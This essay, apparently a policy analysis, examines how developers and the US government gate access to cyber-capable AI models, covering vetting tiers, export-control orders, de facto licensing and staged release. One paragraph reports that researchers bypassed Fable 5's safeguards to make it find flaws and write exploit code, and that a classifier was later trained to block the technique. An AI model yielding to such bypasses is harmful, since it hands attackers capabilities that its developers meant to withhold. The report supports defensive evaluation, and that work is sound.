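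When only a few organizations can get access, it is sensible to choose those whose failure would hurt the most people, but this leaves out everyone whose systems matter only locally. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the first 200 organizations made up one in a thousand of them.

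Anthropic opened a much wider route to access on 6 October, when it reorganized its vetting scheme for security work into three tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
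| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Time to a decision | Two days (target) | Two weeks (target), currently longer | No target; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the middle tier, a testing firm also needs proof of standing in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can produce a recent report or client reference. Every tier forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction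 of data, and by default Anthropic keeps records of use to look for abuse.

These rules should stop most newcomers, because a malicious beginner has no client references. They are less effective against a state, which could register a front company, hire two certified testers and wait a year. They also exclude some honest people. A firm that two good testers founded six months ago can't reach the middle tier without an accreditation or a public credit, and an independent researcher can't reach it at all.

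The clinic's best chance of benefiting is to get the results without using the model. Anthropic accepts applications from security firms whose staff use Claude on a customer's behalf and hand over only the finished work. It has also let companies on its enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In both cases, the developer can offer a narrow service to far more people than it could trust with the model. To use the scanning tool, a customer still needs code to scan and someone to install the fixes.

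PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI began its own program in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels for the GPT-5.5 model: an ordinary version for everyone, one with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work such as authorized break-in tests. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant could strengthen security more broadly, which favors applicants who are already well known. OpenAI acknowledges in its Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect the vetting to prevent all misuse.

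OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. At first it limited the released version to defensive work and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through its program for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). Within days the model was reaching ordinary ChatGPT users (WBAP, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out*, 2026). On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra built to keep research on software flaws within its permitted scope (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

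The companies make nearly all of these choices. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets the companies make money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but only to the same company. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access, which suggests that customers can't buy their way in but also leaves those it refuses with no claim. Published rules are an improvement on the private selection in April, and letting applicants appeal to somebody outside the company would improve the process further.

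### The government as gatekeeper

Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before they share it with "other trusted partners". Classified tests of hacking ability determine which models the process covers. The order set a 1 August deadline for working out the details, including the definition of a "covered frontier model".

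The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision after consulting other officials, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. The government can also help developers choose the partners that get a model next, according to IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so an incumbent in hacking decides which models the government sees first. That may be unavoidable, because few civilian agencies know as much about hacking, but it lets the NSA study a model for its own hacking while judging whether others may have it.

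The US government soon went beyond the voluntary process. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June it received a letter ordering it, under export control law, to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

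The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers no capability beyond what tools already on sale provided. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government had reason to worry that someone had found a bypass within three days of release. Still, comparing the bypass with what other models could already do was the right test, and officials have published no comparison of their own.

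Nationality was also a poor way to select users. The order would have cut off a hospital's security team in Toronto but not a criminal in Texas. In practice, it cut off both of them and every American defender.

The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. The government approved it for a set of American organizations on 26 June, while the company was still negotiating access for other partners at home and abroad. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials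 on protocols for future releases, according to 9to5Mac.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. The limited release began on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI confirms that it told the government who was taking part, and objects to making this arrangement "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The public release followed on 9 July (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

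### Is this licensing?

The executive order expressly rules out a mandatory license, but in October Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. He had made the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He argued that no single step created such a system, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The action against Anthropic also showed every other developer what might happen if it declined a "voluntary" request, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted one.

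Critics with quite different politics agree with him. One, who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), predicted in early June that the order would become an involuntary approval system. The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which could begin with safety and end with restrictions on speech.

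The best argument against calling this arrangement a license is that a license has a legal basis, and this has very little. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export law fits poorly, partly because the category that would have covered model weights belonged to a rule the administration had withdrawn in 2025. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that courts would quickly stop any mandatory scheme not authorized by statute. But a company that loses its main product overnight may prefer to negotiate, even if it expects to win in court eventually. Anthropic complied and had its models back in less than three weeks.

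"Licensing" describes the effect on developers fairly well, though the evidence comes from two companies in one summer. The arrangement lacks safeguards that make licensing tolerable, such as public criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner gives the example of a White House that treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, though he offers no evidence that this has happened.

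Conner accepts that a president may sometimes have to restrict a model quickly, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, provided that they are made public, a court reviews them and Congress can overrule them. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Some secrecy could remain, since the tests themselves might help an attacker. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

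### Central control, wide access or a head start

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post, makes an unusually frank case for central control. The writer expects advanced AI to make some weapons cheap and offense-dominant. As training costs fall, more people will be able to build them, and stopping them will take increasingly intrusive policing. Threats of retaliation can deter a few states but fail as the number of armed actors grows. Better defense wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can exploit whatever defenders have neglected or release two pandemics at once. The writer concludes that a central authority, probably the American and Chinese governments, has to get the strongest AI first and prevent everyone else from building it.

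That would leave most of humanity at the mercy of a few officials. The writer thinks this would probably be all right, because if AI makes goods extremely cheap, even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a very good life for a tiny fraction of their wealth.

A commenter's reply gives the best defense of wide access as a check on power. He argues that people have urges both to dominate and to help others, and that in many people the urge to dominate is much stronger. People who can't threaten the powerful will therefore eventually lose their comforts too. Like Orwell, who wrote about the musket, he thinks cheap guns gave ordinary people power, but he goes further and welcomes cheap weapons that favor attack over defense.

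He is convincing about generous rulers, since the post gives no reason why they would stay generous or why their successors would be. But his answer to the danger from weapons is weak. He says that no terrorist cell could defeat an army, but a germ could kill millions of people without defeating one. A germ is also not much use as a check on rulers, because it can't be aimed at them as a musket could, and they can shelter from it better than their subjects can.

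The argument for wide access is stronger when it doesn't depend on weapons. Opposition parties, journalists, courts and small companies can use strong general models to study what the government does, compete with large firms and organize, and none of them needs help with pathogens. As supporters of central control can point out, the same model often has both the useful and the dangerous abilities, so somebody still has to filter out the dangerous ones, and that gives the filter's owner power. But a company that filters out a few dangerous subjects, in competition with others and under published rules, has far less power than two governments with a monopoly on advanced AI. The post's case for that monopoly holds only if filters fail or someone can build an unfiltered model cheaply. It is much stronger for the distant future the post describes than for the models on sale in 2026.

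Staged access is a compromise between the two. The developer gives defenders the capability first, so they can repair what they can before more people get it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for this reason. The strongest objection is that a head start helps only if defenders use it, and most of the flaws reported to open-source projects remained unpatched seven months later. Stages also tend to last, because a company that earns money from exclusive access, or a government that likes to choose the partners, has a reason to decide that it is too early for the next stage. A developer can partly address this by announcing in advance when each stage will end and what evidence would extend it.

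Staged access works much better for software than for biology, where defenses take years to build. The case for limiting a capability to a few users is therefore strongest for help with dangerous germs, and a developer can restrict that help without restricting much else.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a developer has a new model that finds unknown flaws and turns them into working attacks. In trials, the model enables novices to break into small organizations, which they couldn't do before. It enhances a hostile state's hackers by letting the same staff run three times as many operations. The developer expects somebody to release an equally good open-weight model in six months, which is roughly how long open-weight models usually lag in hacking ability.

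For each option, the developer estimates how much harm the two groups of attackers would add each month and how much defenders would prevent, compared with not deploying the model. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Option | Added by novices | Added by the state | Prevented by defenders | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 more harm |
| Public service with refusals | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 more harm |
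| Refusals and identity checks | 5 | 16 | 20 | 1 more harm |
| Refusals for the public, trusted access for vetted users | 10 | 25 | 50 | 15 less harm |
| Selected defenders only | 0 | 4 | 25 | 21 less harm |
| Government only | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 less harm |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |

Refusals stop 90 percent of the harm from novices but only half of the harm from the state, which can pay people to look for bypasses. Trusted access slightly increases the harm from the state because some of its front companies will pass the vetting. It still does well overall because vetted defenders prevent much more harm than defenders who keep running into refusals.

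Giving access to selected defenders works best at first. After three months they have scanned most of their own software, so the harm they prevent falls from $25 million a month to $12 million. This reduces their net benefit to $8 million a month, less than the $15 million from trusted access. The developer should therefore start with selected defenders and move to trusted access in the fourth month. Over the six months, this gives a net benefit of $108 million, compared with $90 million for trusted access from the start and $87 million for staying with selected defenders.

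Several facts could change the plan:

- **How well the refusals work.** If testing showed that they let through less than 4 percent of the harm from novices, instead of 10 percent, trusted access would be better from the first day.
- **How fast defenders make repairs.** If they prevented only 60 percent of the harm expected, trusted access would do $5 million more harm than good each month, while the selected group would still do some good. The developer should then delay the second stage and pay for repairs.
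- **Whether the first group can keep the model safe.** If the state stole a copy and had full use of it, it would add $40 million of harm a month, more than the selected defenders prevent. Each new partner is another place to steal from, so the developer should check a partner's security before admitting it.
- **Whether attackers already have an equal.** If a comparable open-weight model is already out, both groups of attackers have the capability at baseline. Withholding the new model would then protect hardly anyone and would inconvenience defenders who rely on it.

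The table counts only money. It makes government-only access look harmless and slightly useful because it leaves out what a government might do with a capability nobody else has. If the government could use the model to read its opponents' messages, the developer should reject government-only access even if the monthly benefit were much larger than $3 million. The same concern applies to the first group of defenders if it includes police or intelligence agencies. The developer should publish who is in the group and why, and let an outside body hear complaints from those it turned down.

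The type of harm matters more than any of these figures. If the model helped novices make a dangerous virus instead of breaking into computers, defenders would prevent almost none of the harm in six months, and a single success could do more damage than every cyberattack in the table. The developer should then give that help only to scientists whose work requires it, and should not deploy the model if it can't separate that help from the model's other uses.
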